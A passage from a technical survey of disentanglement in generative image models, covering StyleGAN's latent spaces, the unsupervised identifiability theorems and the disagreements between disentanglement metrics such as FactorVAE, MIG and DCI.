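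This is stronger evidence than mixed faces judged by eye, and it shows the same order from large features to colour. It also has the same limit, since shape and illumination share layers. The measurements describe codes from the encoder, so they depend partly on how it learned to spread information over the layers.

### The missing-combination argument

Sorting by layer would be possible without a mapping network, since styles could come directly from $z$. Karras and colleagues added W because training data can lack some combinations of factors, as in their example of faces with no long-haired men. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

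1. The code $z$ follows a distribution that the researcher fixes before training, such as a normal distribution, and this distribution has no gaps.
2. To match the training data, the generator has to produce each combination of traits as often as it occurs there. The codes for a combination must therefore have the same total probability as the combination has in the data.
3. Long-haired men never occur in the data, so the codes that produce them must have a total probability of zero.
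4. If one direction in Z changed only masculinity and another changed only hair length, all the way across the space, some codes would have high values of both and would produce long-haired men.

The fourth statement contradicts the third, so Z cannot have two such directions. The map from Z to the traits has to bend until the forbidden combination disappears, and a straight path through Z then changes both traits at once. A real generator meets the second condition only approximately, so its map may bend less.

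W avoids this bending because it does not have to follow a fixed distribution. The mapping network determines where the codes $w$ fall, and it can leave part of W empty. If the empty part is the region for long-haired men, masculinity and hair length can each vary along a straight line through the rest of W. The mapping network now does the bending, and the images and their frequencies can stay exactly the same.

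Some problems with a fixed input distribution remain even with the mapping network. *Learning disconnected manifolds* (2020) deals with data that fall into entirely separate groups. A continuous generator with a single-peaked input distribution always produces a connected set of images, so some codes must give poor images that lie between the groups. This result also applies to StyleGAN, because its mapping and synthesis networks together form one continuous function of $z$.

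The argument is also in tension with style mixing, which pairs the coarse styles of one code with the fine styles of another, whatever traits they carry. If the coarse layers set one trait and the fine layers another, the mixed images would include combinations missing from the data. Traits that depend on each other are therefore easier to handle within one group of layers. Karras and colleagues found that training with mixing appeared to distort W somewhat, and suspected that mixing made factors spanning several scales harder to encode.

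### The straightening hypothesis

The argument so far shows only that W can be disentangled. The mapping network could also leave the factors curved or curve them further, and the loss has no term that rewards straightening them. Karras and colleagues hypothesized that realistic images are easier to generate from a disentangled representation, so training should push the mapping network to straighten the factors. They expected W to be less entangled than Z, but did not claim that it would be fully disentangled.

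They supported the hypothesis by showing that deeper mapping networks improved both image quality and their separability score. But their training curves give some reason to doubt it. After training reached full resolution, FID kept falling while perceptual path length slowly rose, and they took this to mean that improving the images made the representation more entangled. If disentanglement always made realistic images easier to produce, the two measures should have improved together.

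Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, examined the shape of W in StyleGAN2. They used the singular vectors of the mapping network's matrix of derivatives to find the directions in which the network spreads its outputs most at a given point. These directions would agree from place to place if W had no large-scale bends, but they did not, so the researchers concluded that W is still warped overall. When they moved codes a long way in a straight line, directions that two earlier methods had chosen for the whole of W soon ruined the faces, while directions calculated at the starting point did much less damage. W may still be straighter than Z, but a direction that works well for one face may work less well for another.

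### Directions instead of designated codes

StyleGAN has no equivalent of the discrete and continuous variables that a researcher specifies for InfoGAN. All 512 numbers in $w$ are continuous and none has an assigned role, so a yes-or-no property such as eyeglasses has to correspond to some region of a continuous space.

The design also gives no reason to expect each number in $w$ to control a single factor. Each style is an affine function of $w$, so if the axes of W were rotated, the affine maps could undo the rotation and the synthesis network would make the same images. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, found that a single number in W usually affects several attributes of a StyleGAN2 image. They attributed this to each number feeding into all the styles of a layer, so they studied the styles themselves, which together form the space S. In a StyleGAN2 that makes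 1024 × 1024 images, S has 9,088 dimensions. Researchers also use W+, which has 9,216 dimensions because it gives each of the 18 layers its own $w$.

StyleGAN's promise is therefore that useful directions exist, and somebody has to find them after training. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, did so with labels. They generated faces, used classifiers to score attributes such as age and smiling, and fitted a flat boundary in latent space between the faces with and without each attribute. The unit vector $n$ at right angles to the boundary is the control, and adding a multiple of it to the code strengthens the attribute. If a first direction $n_1$ also changes a second attribute, whose direction is $n_2$, they replace it with

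$$n_1 - (n_1^T n_2)\,n_2$$

which removes the part of $n_1$ that lies along $n_2$. Shen and colleagues needed this correction for pairs such as age and eyeglasses, which tend to occur together. Their method also worked in the Z space of Progressive GAN, so the existence of such directions is not peculiar to StyleGAN.

Wu and colleagues needed less supervision to find controls in S. They took 10 to 30 images with the desired attribute and looked for the style numbers that differed most consistently from the average. Both methods use information about the factors after training. InfoGAN's users also have to look at the images to learn what each code does, but they have only a handful of codes to check.

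Moving a code along an arbitrary direction in W rarely changes only one attribute. Karras and colleagues took the code of a particular face and moved it through the average $w$, which produces a kind of average face, to the opposite side. The viewpoint, glasses, age, colouring and hair length often flipped together. Editing a photograph is harder still, because the user must first find a code that reproduces it. According to *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), this step and the limited range of images a fixed generator can make still restrict how well StyleGAN's fine-grained controls work on real images.

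### StyleGAN2

Most StyleGAN images contain blobs that look like water droplets. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, traced them to AdaIN, which normalises each feature map separately and so destroys information about the maps' relative strengths. The researchers hypothesised that the generator had learned to preserve this information by creating a small, intense spike. The spike dominates a map's mean and standard deviation, which lets the generator set the strength of the signal everywhere else. The droplets disappeared when the researchers removed the normalisation. If they were right, information about signal strength passed between layers despite AdaIN, and the effect of each style was never fully confined to one convolution.

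Removing normalisation altogether would have spoiled style mixing, because a style can amplify a feature map tenfold or more and later layers could not cope with the result. StyleGAN2 instead builds the correction into the weights of the convolution. If $w_{ijk}$ is the weight from input map $i$ to output map $j$ at position $k$ of the filter (a different use of the letter from the code $w$), and $s_i$ is the style's scale for map $i$, then

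$$w'_{ijk} = s_i\, w_{ijk}, \qquad w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (w'_{ijk})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first step applies the style. The second, called demodulation, divides by the amount by which the style would be expected to change the strength of the output. It relies on assumptions about typical inputs and not on the actual feature maps, so it is a weaker correction than AdaIN. StyleGAN2 also drops the bias from the style, leaving one number per feature map, and adds noise outside the part of the layer that the style controls.

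Another change affects the comparison with InfoGAN. StyleGAN2 adds a term to the generator's training that penalises uneven responses to small steps in W:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,y}\bigl(\lVert J_w^T y \rVert_2 - a\bigr)^2$$

$J_w$ is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to $w$, $y$ is an image of random values, and $a$ is a running average of the lengths $\lVert J_w^T y \rVert_2$. The penalty is smallest when a step of a given size in W changes the image by the same amount, regardless of the step's starting point or direction. Because the training objective itself therefore favours a smooth W, results from StyleGAN2 cannot be credited to architecture alone.

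Karras and colleagues also stopped growing the networks from low to high resolution during training, a method that had made details such as teeth stay in place while the head turned. With larger networks as well, FID on FFHQ fell from 4.40 to 2.84. Demodulation contributed almost nothing to that improvement.

### StyleGAN3

In StyleGAN2, fine details such as hair and fur still tend to stick to fixed pixel positions while the object moves. In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) found that the generator picked up pixel coordinates from image borders, noise inputs and imperfect filtering. For StyleGAN3, they redesigned the filtering throughout and replaced the learned constant with a pattern of smooth waves, which can shift and rotate by any amount. They also removed the noise inputs, made the mapping network shallower, and trained without style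 mixing or the smoothness penalty.

StyleGAN3 therefore dropped much of the 2018 design, and its FID stayed close to StyleGAN2's. Even without style mixing during training, combining the styles of two faces rarely produced a broken image, and pose, face shape, hair length and glasses still seemed to follow the coarse layers. Some control was lost, however, because masculine or feminine features no longer came reliably from one of the two faces. On photographs of beaches, StyleGAN3 also seemed to produce fewer kinds of scene, and Karras and colleagues suspected that the missing noise was the cause.

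StyleGAN3 also has something close to a designated code. A learned layer turns $w$ into an explicit rotation and shift of the starting pattern, and a user can add a chosen angle or shift. In *Third Time's the Charm?*, Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022) tested how well this control is isolated by giving each layer its own code. The first layer's code sets the rotation and shift, but changing only the second layer's code also tilted the face while altering its shape and eyes.

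## The view that unlabelled data cannot determine the factors

InfoGAN and StyleGAN learn from unlabelled images. Sceptics argue that such images cannot determine the underlying factors, because a generator that mixes the factors can produce exactly the same images as one that separates them. They accept that training sometimes produces a generator that separates them, but attribute this to something other than the data.

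### An older problem in statistics

The argument comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering independent sources from recordings that mix them, such as the voices of several speakers picked up by several microphones. The method works if each recording is a weighted sum of the voices and at most one voice has a Gaussian (normal) distribution. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that the method fails with Gaussian sources because no data can show whether the sources have been rotated.

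An image generator is highly nonlinear. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can take any form, and they constructed families of them.

The Darmois construction, a standard tool in this literature, shows that any pixel could count as a factor if independence were the only test. For any two pixels, the first factor is the brightness of the first pixel. The second factor is the second pixel's brightness rank among all images with the same first-pixel brightness, scaled to run from 0 to 1. This rank is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, whatever the first pixel's brightness, so the two factors are independent. Together they also determine the brightness of both pixels.

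### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, brought this argument to disentanglement in a paper that appeared at a conference in 2019. Their theorem concerns a code $z$ of two or more independent numbers with a probability density. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$, from the range of the codes onto itself, for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and

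$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u$$

This condition means that changing any one number in $z$ changes every number in $f(z)$, so the two codes are completely entangled.

Suppose that a generator $G$ is perfectly disentangled. A second generator that applies $f to its code before passing it to $G$ produces the same images in the same proportions. A method that receives only images cannot distinguish the two generators, so any representation it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one of them. Locatello and colleagues called this result perhaps unsurprising given the work on ICA. They considered the explicit construction of completely entangled codes to be new.

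### Rotating continuous codes

The simplest case is the 45-degree rotation from the earlier example of a shape's two positions. For two independent standard normal codes, it is

$$c_1' = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad c_2' = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The new codes each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the pair $c'$ has the same distribution as $c$.

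InfoGAN's reward for mutual information does not break the tie between the original generator, $G(z, c)$, and the rotated one, $G(z, c')$. Anyone who knows $c$ can work out $c'$, and the reverse, so

$$I(c;\, G(z, c')) = I(c';\, G(z, c')) = I(c;\, G(z, c))$$

The last step holds because $c'$ and $c$ have the same distribution. Both terms of the InfoGAN objective are then equal for the two generators. Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2020) made the same point in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*, noting that even a fully entangled code can reach infinite mutual information. In practice, InfoGAN maximises a bound that depends on the form of $Q$, which may favour one of the two generators.

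InfoGAN's continuous codes are uniform between −1 and 1, and a plain rotation would turn their square into a diamond and change the images. The proof by Locatello and colleagues avoids this with a detour:

1. Convert each uniform code to a standard normal value with the same rank, so that the median becomes 0 and the 75th percentile becomes 0.67.
2. Rotate the normal values.
3. Convert each result back to a uniform code with the same rank.

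Every step preserves independence, and the last restores the original distribution. Two codes show the effect:

| Original code | Normal values | After rotation | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | (0.67, 0) | (0.48, 0.48) | (0.37, 0.37) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.67, 0.67) | (0, 0.95) | (0, 0.66) |

Codes that originally differed only in their second number end up differing in both. If the generator uses its two numbers for horizontal and vertical position, traversing the second code now moves the shape horizontally and vertically at once.

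Rotating normal codes still leaves straight directions that control one factor each, which is all that Karras and colleagues hoped for from StyleGAN. A swirl, in which the angle of rotation grows with a code's distance from the centre, removes even these directions. Each ring of codes turns as a whole, so a pair of standard normal codes keeps its distribution, but the path along which only one factor changes becomes a spiral.

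The theorem does not cover W, because the numbers in $w$ need not be independent, although Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent codes. W can be rotated, and it can also be warped in any reversible way that the synthesis network can undo. How easily the network can undo a warp depends on its design, so the sceptical argument does not rule out StyleGAN's architecture as a source of separation.

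### Relabelling discrete codes

The theorem requires a probability density, which discrete codes do not have, so InfoGAN's ten-way codes need a separate argument. Take two independent codes $a$ and $b$, each with $K$ equally likely values from 0 to $K-1$, and replace the pair $(a, b)$ with

$$(a,\; a + b \bmod K)$$

where "mod $K$" means that counting starts again at 0 after $K-1$. For any given $a$, adding it to $b$ only shuffles the values of $b$. The new second code is therefore still uniform and independent of $a$, and one can recover $b$ by subtraction.

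With $K = 3$, let one generator use $a$ for shape (square, ellipse, heart) and $b$ for position (left, middle, right). A second generator uses $a$ for shape and $(a + b) \bmod 3$ for position. Both make all nine combinations equally often, and in both the codes carry $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits, of information about the image. With $b$ fixed at 0, as $a$ runs through its values, the first generator shows a square, an ellipse and a heart, all on the left. The second shows a square on the left, an ellipse in the middle and a heart on the right.

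In the rival, $b$ still controls position alone. Replacing the pair with $(a + b,\; a + 2b)$, again mod 3, makes each code change both shape and position. Any one-to-one assignment of the nine code pairs to the nine combinations of shape and position gives the same images and the same mutual information. There are 9! = 362,880 such assignments, and only 72, or one in 5,040, give each factor its own code.

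This argument depends on equal probabilities. If $b$ were usually 0, the most common value of $a + b \bmod K$ would depend on $a$, and the images would appear in different proportions. InfoGAN's discrete codes are all uniform, so the argument applies to them.

### The large-scale study

Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models to find out how often training goes wrong in practice, which the theorem does not cover. They trained six methods at six strengths of regularisation on seven datasets, with 50 random seeds for each setting. The datasets were dSprites, three versions of it with added colour, noise or a painted background, 3DShapes, and sets of images of cars and toys. They scored every model with six measures of disentanglement.

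All six methods were variants of the VAE, and Locatello and colleagues trained no GANs. The longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), increased the totals to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets but kept the same six methods.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. Locatello and colleagues attributed the remaining 41% to the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights among other things. No method was consistently best, and a run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

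Picking out the good runs without labels was just as hard. Measures available without labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also tested whether settings that did well in one experiment would do well in another. A setting chosen on one seed matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and score. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score was different too.

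Such large differences between seeds would be expected if the data do not determine the solution, but they do not prove it, because training that often gets stuck in poor solutions would also give uneven results. The theorem applies to any method that learns from images alone, but the percentages describe only six kinds of VAE, so they are even weaker evidence about GANs. Locatello and colleagues gave every model the same convolutional architecture, which they acknowledged as a limitation, so they did not test the explanation that Karras and colleagues offer for StyleGAN. Several of the VAE methods also penalise mutual information between code and image, which InfoGAN rewards.

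### The reply from inductive bias

Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility of unsupervised disentanglement. Their theorem concerns arbitrary generators, and they noted that real data may have structure that a well-chosen inductive bias could exploit. The bias must lead the model to a specific set of solutions, and it must suit the dataset so that those solutions match the true factors.

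The theorem shows that the separated and entangled generators make the same images, but not that they are equally easy to learn. An entangled generator also has to compute the scrambling function, so training may tend to favour the separated one. The straightening hypothesis of Karras and colleagues is a proposal of this kind.

Those who give this reply concede the sceptics' main point, because they attribute separation to the model's biases and not to the data. In practice, it is also hard to check whether a bias suits a dataset if the factors are unknown, and anyone who knows the factors could use them as labels.

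### Assumptions that suffice

Other researchers have looked for exact assumptions under which the factors become identifiable. *PDGMM-VAE* (2026) lists several routes, including auxiliary variables, restrictions on the generator and sparsity. Auxiliary variables are extra observations that carry information about the factors, such as labels, and according to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), they resolve the problem. Hyvärinen's *Publications* page lists methods from 2016 and 2017 that instead provably recover the sources from their temporal structure. Both solutions need more than a collection of separate, unlabelled images, which is all that InfoGAN and StyleGAN have.

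Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, keep the images unlabelled and restrict the generator instead. They require that small changes in different factors alter the image in orthogonal ways:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

Here $f$ is the generator, and each derivative lists how much each pixel changes when one factor moves slightly. Multiplying the two lists pixel by pixel and adding up the products must give zero.

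This condition can rule out the rotated generator. Let $p$ and $q$ be the pixel changes for two factors, with $p^\top q = 0$. After a 45-degree rotation, the two codes produce the changes $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ and $(q-p)/\sqrt2$, whose product is

$$\frac{\lVert q \rVert^2 - \lVert p \rVert^2}{2}$$

This is zero only if both factors change the image by the same amount, so the rotated generator breaks the orthogonality rule when one factor has a larger effect. But moving a white square sideways or upwards changes about the same number of pixels, so orthogonality alone cannot separate its horizontal position from its vertical position.

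Simon and colleagues therefore add a condition on the factors. They prove that the factors are identifiable, up to their order and the scale of each, if they are independent and at most one is Gaussian. They also prove this for dependent factors if each has a limited range and every combination of values can occur. Both results require a smooth, reversible generator and limits on how the factors interact.

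The theorem of Locatello and colleagues still holds, because it concerns generators without these restrictions. Simon and colleagues accept that orthogonality is not enough on its own. They give the example of a ball on a field, where either Cartesian coordinates or distance and angle can describe the ball's position. Both descriptions are orthogonal, so choosing between them requires a further assumption.

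To test the theory, they trained 720 normalising flows, which are reversible generative networks, on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Flows with and without an orthogonality penalty fitted the data equally well, but those without it consistently failed to recover the factors. Those with it often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent.

Simon and colleagues then removed the source of orthogonality from a VAE. The encoder of a standard VAE treats the code numbers as independent for each image, and earlier work had shown that this pushes the network towards orthogonality. They replaced it with a more flexible encoder and left the rest of the model unchanged. On one disentanglement score, where 1 is best, the average over ten seeds fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. The original VAE's 3DShapes scores varied widely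 between seeds, but the other four disentanglement scores also fell on both datasets. All the models in the study by Locatello and colleagues had the standard kind of encoder, so they gave unreliable results even with a bias towards separation.

Neither InfoGAN (2016) nor StyleGAN (2018) fully meets these conditions. InfoGAN's uniform codes have a suitable distribution, but its objective does not require orthogonality. StyleGAN2's smoothness penalty favours an orthogonal generator, but the generator stays orthogonal under any rotation of W, so the penalty cannot determine the axes. A photograph dataset with no long-haired men also violates the requirement that every combination can occur. Simon and colleagues describe enforcing orthogonality efficiently in high dimensions as an open problem.

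Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, accept less precise factors in return for weaker assumptions. They build on a 2024 theorem that allows dependent factors and any smooth, reversible generator, but assumes that each factor's probability density jumps at certain thresholds, whatever the values of the other factors. For example, sizes just below a threshold might be common and sizes just above it rare, for every shape and position. Together the thresholds form a grid in the space of factors. The generator can bend this grid but cannot erase it, so a method that straightens the grid can recover each image's cell.

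The result is a coarse value for each factor, such as small, medium or large, and not the exact size. It also requires the jumps to exist, and a factor spread evenly over its range has none inside that range. Barin Pacela and colleagues found the principle hard to turn into a training method, because density estimates become unreliable with many factors. They therefore looked for steep slopes in the densities of single factors and pairs, and their method outperformed the alternatives they tested on standard disentanglement datasets.

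## Scores that compare codes with known factors

Most of the evidence for InfoGAN and StyleGAN described so far comes from people looking at images. Kim and Mnih argued in *Disentangling by Factorising* that comparing methods reliably by eye would require inspecting traversals for many images, random seeds and stages of training. Synthetic datasets such as dSprites can avoid this because they include the value of every factor used to draw each image.

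The usual protocol is to run an encoder over several thousand of these images and compare the resulting codes with the recorded factors. A VAE's encoder outputs a distribution, and Locatello and colleagues used its mean as the code. InfoGAN's network $Q$ can serve as the encoder, but StyleGAN needs an added one. Below, $v_1, \dots, v_K$ are the known factors and $c_1, \dots, c_d$ are the dimensions of the code.

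### The FactorVAE score

Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score, which later authors named after the model introduced in the same paper, to fix a flaw in an older test. The older test holds one factor fixed within each pair of images, averages the absolute differences between their codes, and trains a linear classifier to predict which factor was fixed. It can give 100% even when a model has separated all the factors but one, because the classifier can identify the missing factor when all the others vary. Kim and Mnih gave the example of a VAE that ignored the rotation of the dSprites shapes but still scored 100% when shape was left out of the tested factors.

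Their replacement has five steps:

1. Pick a factor, such as size, and a value for it. Draw a batch of images that share this value and differ at random in everything else.
2. Encode the images and divide each code dimension by its standard deviation over the whole dataset.
3. Find the dimension that varies least within the batch.
4. Repeat this for many batches, and assign each dimension to the factor that most often stayed fixed when that dimension varied least.
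5. Use these assignments to guess the fixed factor in further batches. The score is the share of correct guesses.

If $V_{jk}$ counts the batches in which factor $k$ stayed fixed and dimension $j$ varied least, the guess for a new batch is

$$\hat k = \arg\max_k V_{j^*k}, \qquad j^* = \arg\min_j \frac{\text{Var}_{\text{batch}}(c_j)}{\text{Var}_{\text{data}}(c_j)}$$

Random guessing gives a FactorVAE score of $1/K$ for a dataset with $K$ factors, however many dimensions the code has. dSprites has five factors, so chance is 0.2 and a score of 0.6 is only halfway from chance to perfect.

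The score treats discrete and continuous factors the same way, since the images in a batch can share a shape just as they can share a size. For discrete codes, Kim and Mnih replaced the variance with half the proportion of image pairs whose codes differ. Surplus dimensions have little effect on the score, because Locatello and colleagues removed any dimension that hardly varied across the dataset, and the score doesn't penalize two dimensions for encoding the same factor. But the procedure requires batches in which one factor is fixed and the others vary freely, so, as Kim and Mnih acknowledged, it can't be used on datasets with missing combinations of factors or dependent factors.

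The score's main weakness is that a dimension only has to vary less than the others. Suppose that two independent factors have equal variance and that each code dimension is a blend of them:

$$c_1 = 0.6\,v_1 + 0.4\,v_2, \qquad c_2 = 0.4\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$$

Fixing $v_1$ leaves $c_1$ with 31% of its usual variance and $c_2$ with 69%. Since $c_1$ varies least, the guess is correct. Fixing $v_2$ has the reverse effect, so that guess is also correct. With large batches, these badly entangled codes get a perfect score of 1.

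### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), a different group from InfoGAN's creators, wanted a score that needs no classifier. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, they objected that both earlier tests depend on batch size. When they scored 20 VAEs with the older test, larger batches raised the scores, narrowed the differences between models and changed their ranking. Kim and Mnih, however, had found the FactorVAE score much less sensitive to such settings.

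The mutual information gap, or MIG, compares the two code dimensions that are most informative about each factor:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{H(v_k)}\left( I(c_{j_k}; v_k) - \max_{j \neq j_k} I(c_j; v_k) \right)$$

Here $c_{j_k}$ is the dimension with the highest mutual information with $v_k$. Dividing by the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. Chen, Li and colleagues used a gap because a code can have a high maximum and still spread a factor over several dimensions, by rotation or duplication.

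Two factors that are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, show how the gap works. Each has an entropy of 1 bit.

- With the codes $(v_1, v_2)$, one dimension carries the whole bit about each factor and the other carries nothing. Both gaps are 1, so MIG is 1.
- With the codes $(v_1, v_1+v_2)$, the sum is 0 or 2 half the time, which reveals both bits, and 1 the other half, which reveals neither. The sum therefore carries half a bit about each factor. The gap for $v_1$ is 1 − 0.5 and the gap for $v_2$ is 0.5 − 0, so MIG is 0.5.
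- With the codes $(v_1+v_2, v_1-v_2)$, each dimension carries half a bit about each factor. Both gaps are 0, so MIG is 0, although the two dimensions together still determine both bits.

An average can also hide which factor has the low score. The relabelled discrete codes $(a, a+b \bmod K)$ from the sceptics' argument have a gap of 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so their MIG is also 0.5. The gap for $b$ is 0 because the second code on its own carries no information about $b$.

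MIG suits discrete factors in principle, since mutual information does not depend on the order of the categories, but Chen, Li and colleagues left out the shape factor of dSprites in their own tests and treated it as noise. For continuous codes, researchers have to estimate the mutual information. Locatello and colleagues sorted each dimension's values into 20 bins and counted how often each bin occurred with each factor value, so the result depends on the binning. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) tested scores on codes with increasingly nonlinear relations to their factors and found that scores based on binning generally did poorly. A version of MIG with a bin-free estimator was more stable, but it also declined once the relation became strongly nonlinear.

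A perfect MIG may also be impossible to reach. An ellipse looks the same after half a turn, so no encoder can recover its full rotation from a dSprites image. The best dSprites model that Chen, Li and colleagues trained reached 0.53. They inspected their models and found that those near 0.5 already looked disentangled, while those near 0.2 were still entangled. A MIG of 0.5 on dSprites is therefore a much better result than a FactorVAE score of 0.5.

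### DCI and related scores

In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) propose three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They train one regression model per factor to predict that factor from the whole code, then measure how much each model relies on each dimension of the code. This gives a matrix in which $R_{jk}$ is the importance of dimension $j$ for predicting factor $k$.

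Disentanglement asks whether each dimension is important for only one factor. Each row of the matrix becomes a set of proportions, whose entropy is low if one factor dominates:

$$p_{jk} = \frac{R_{jk}}{\sum_{k'} R_{jk'}}, \qquad D_j = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{jk} \log_K p_{jk}$$

The score $D_j$ is 1 if dimension $j$ matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score averages the $D_j$, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance, so dimensions that predict nothing have almost no effect on it.

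Completeness asks whether each factor depends on only one dimension, and uses the columns instead:

$$\tilde p_{jk} = \frac{R_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} R_{j'k}}, \qquad C_k = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \tilde p_{jk} \log_d \tilde p_{jk}$$

Overall completeness is the average of the completeness scores for each factor. Informativeness is the models' prediction error, so lower is better, although some later papers convert it to an accuracy.

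Extra dimensions affect completeness because they change the base of the logarithm. If a factor is spread evenly over two dimensions, its completeness is 0 when the code has only those two. Adding eight dimensions that carry no information raises it to 0.70. Completeness scores are therefore hard to compare between codes of different lengths.

The scores also depend on the choice of regression model. Eastwood and Williams scored InfoGAN and several VAEs on rendered teapots with both lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Under lasso, disentanglement was 0.67 for a standard VAE and 0.66 for β-VAE, a version that holds its codes closer to the prior. Under the random forest, the same codes scored 0.86 and 0.90. A random forest can fit curved relationships that lasso misses. It can also predict categories, so it suits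 discrete factors such as shape better.

Three other common scores are SAP, modularity and explicitness. SAP uses a simple model to predict each factor from one dimension at a time, then averages over factors the difference in prediction score between the two best dimensions. Modularity measures how little information each dimension carries about factors other than its main one. Explicitness measures how well a simple classifier can read a factor's values from the whole code.

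### Five codes for the same two bits

The table extends the coin-flip example to show which properties of a code raise each score. It adds one code that packs both bits into a single number, $2v_1+v_2$, and has a second dimension of pure noise, and another code that stores each bit twice. The FactorVAE scores assume large batches. The DCI scores use the weights of a linear regression that divides weight equally between identical dimensions.

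| Code | FactorVAE score (chance is 0.5) | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(v_1, v_2)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(v_1, v_1+v_2)$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| $(v_1+v_2, v_1-v_2)$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(2v_1+v_2, \text{noise})$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| $(v_1, v_1, v_2, v_2)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The packed code gets a perfect MIG although a single dimension holds both factors. Each factor has only one informative dimension, and MIG does not penalise the two factors for sharing it. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) therefore classes MIG and SAP as measures of completeness. The problem also occurs in trained models. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that strong regularisation on a simple dataset gathered all the factors in one dimension and produced a high MIG, so its experiments excluded such models.

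The duplicated code has the opposite fault. None of its dimensions mixes the two bits, but its MIG is still 0. Whether a score should penalize duplication depends on how the code will be used. A person editing images would prefer one control per factor, but some factors need more than one number. For example, an angle stored as a single number jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, while its sine and cosine change smoothly.

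### Where the scores disagree

Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 scores in *Measuring Disentanglement* and tested how far they agree. They trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of regularisation strength and code length on images of cars, and again on images of toys, then ranked the models by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were negatively correlated. Two people who used different scores to choose a model would have picked different ones, even if both scores were meant to measure the same property.

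Trained models cannot show which score is wrong, because nobody knows exactly how their codes relate to the factors. Carbonneau and colleagues therefore constructed codes by formula and changed one property at a time:

- **Noise.** They gradually replaced perfect codes for eight factors with random numbers. Most scores fell from 1 to about 0, but DCI with lasso still gave pure noise more than 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness. Lasso always finds some chance relations, and DCI compares their sizes even when the predictions are useless. MIG was sensitive in the other direction and fell quickly with moderate noise.
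- **Mixing.** They blended each factor with its neighbour. MIG and DCI fell as the blend became more even. The FactorVAE score stayed high, and the older test gave a perfect score even to an equal blend.
- **Sine and cosine.** When two dimensions stored each angle, the FactorVAE score and DCI disentanglement with a random forest were both 1.0, while MIG was 0.0. MIG was also 0.0 whether a code held two copies of each factor or four.
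- **Unmeasured factors.** They kept the codes perfect but scored them against only some of the eight factors. Most scores stayed at 1, but the modularity score fell because it counts dimensions that carry unlisted factors.

They judged DCI with a random forest the best score overall, although it requires heavy computation and the forest must be tuned. They also recommended reporting each property and each factor separately. Even with 10,000 images, the FactorVAE score and DCI with a random forest typically differed by about 0.03 from their values on 100,000 images, so smaller differences between models mean little.

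Later results show the same disagreement. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) compares VAEs on 3DShapes over three seeds. DIP-VAE-II had the best DCI score (0.867) and FactorVAE score (0.996), but β-VAE had the best MIG, at only 0.169. DIP-VAE-II therefore had a near-perfect FactorVAE score but a MIG below 0.169.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found faults in DCI disentanglement as well. They also constructed codes by formula, and the score remained perfect when nine of ten factors were missing from the code. This happens because a dimension that carries the one remaining factor is important for no other factor, so its entropy is zero. The informativeness score should reveal the loss, but many papers leave it out. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) and *Steering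 Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) report only the disentanglement part of DCI. Both also report the FactorVAE score, which would fall if factors were missing.

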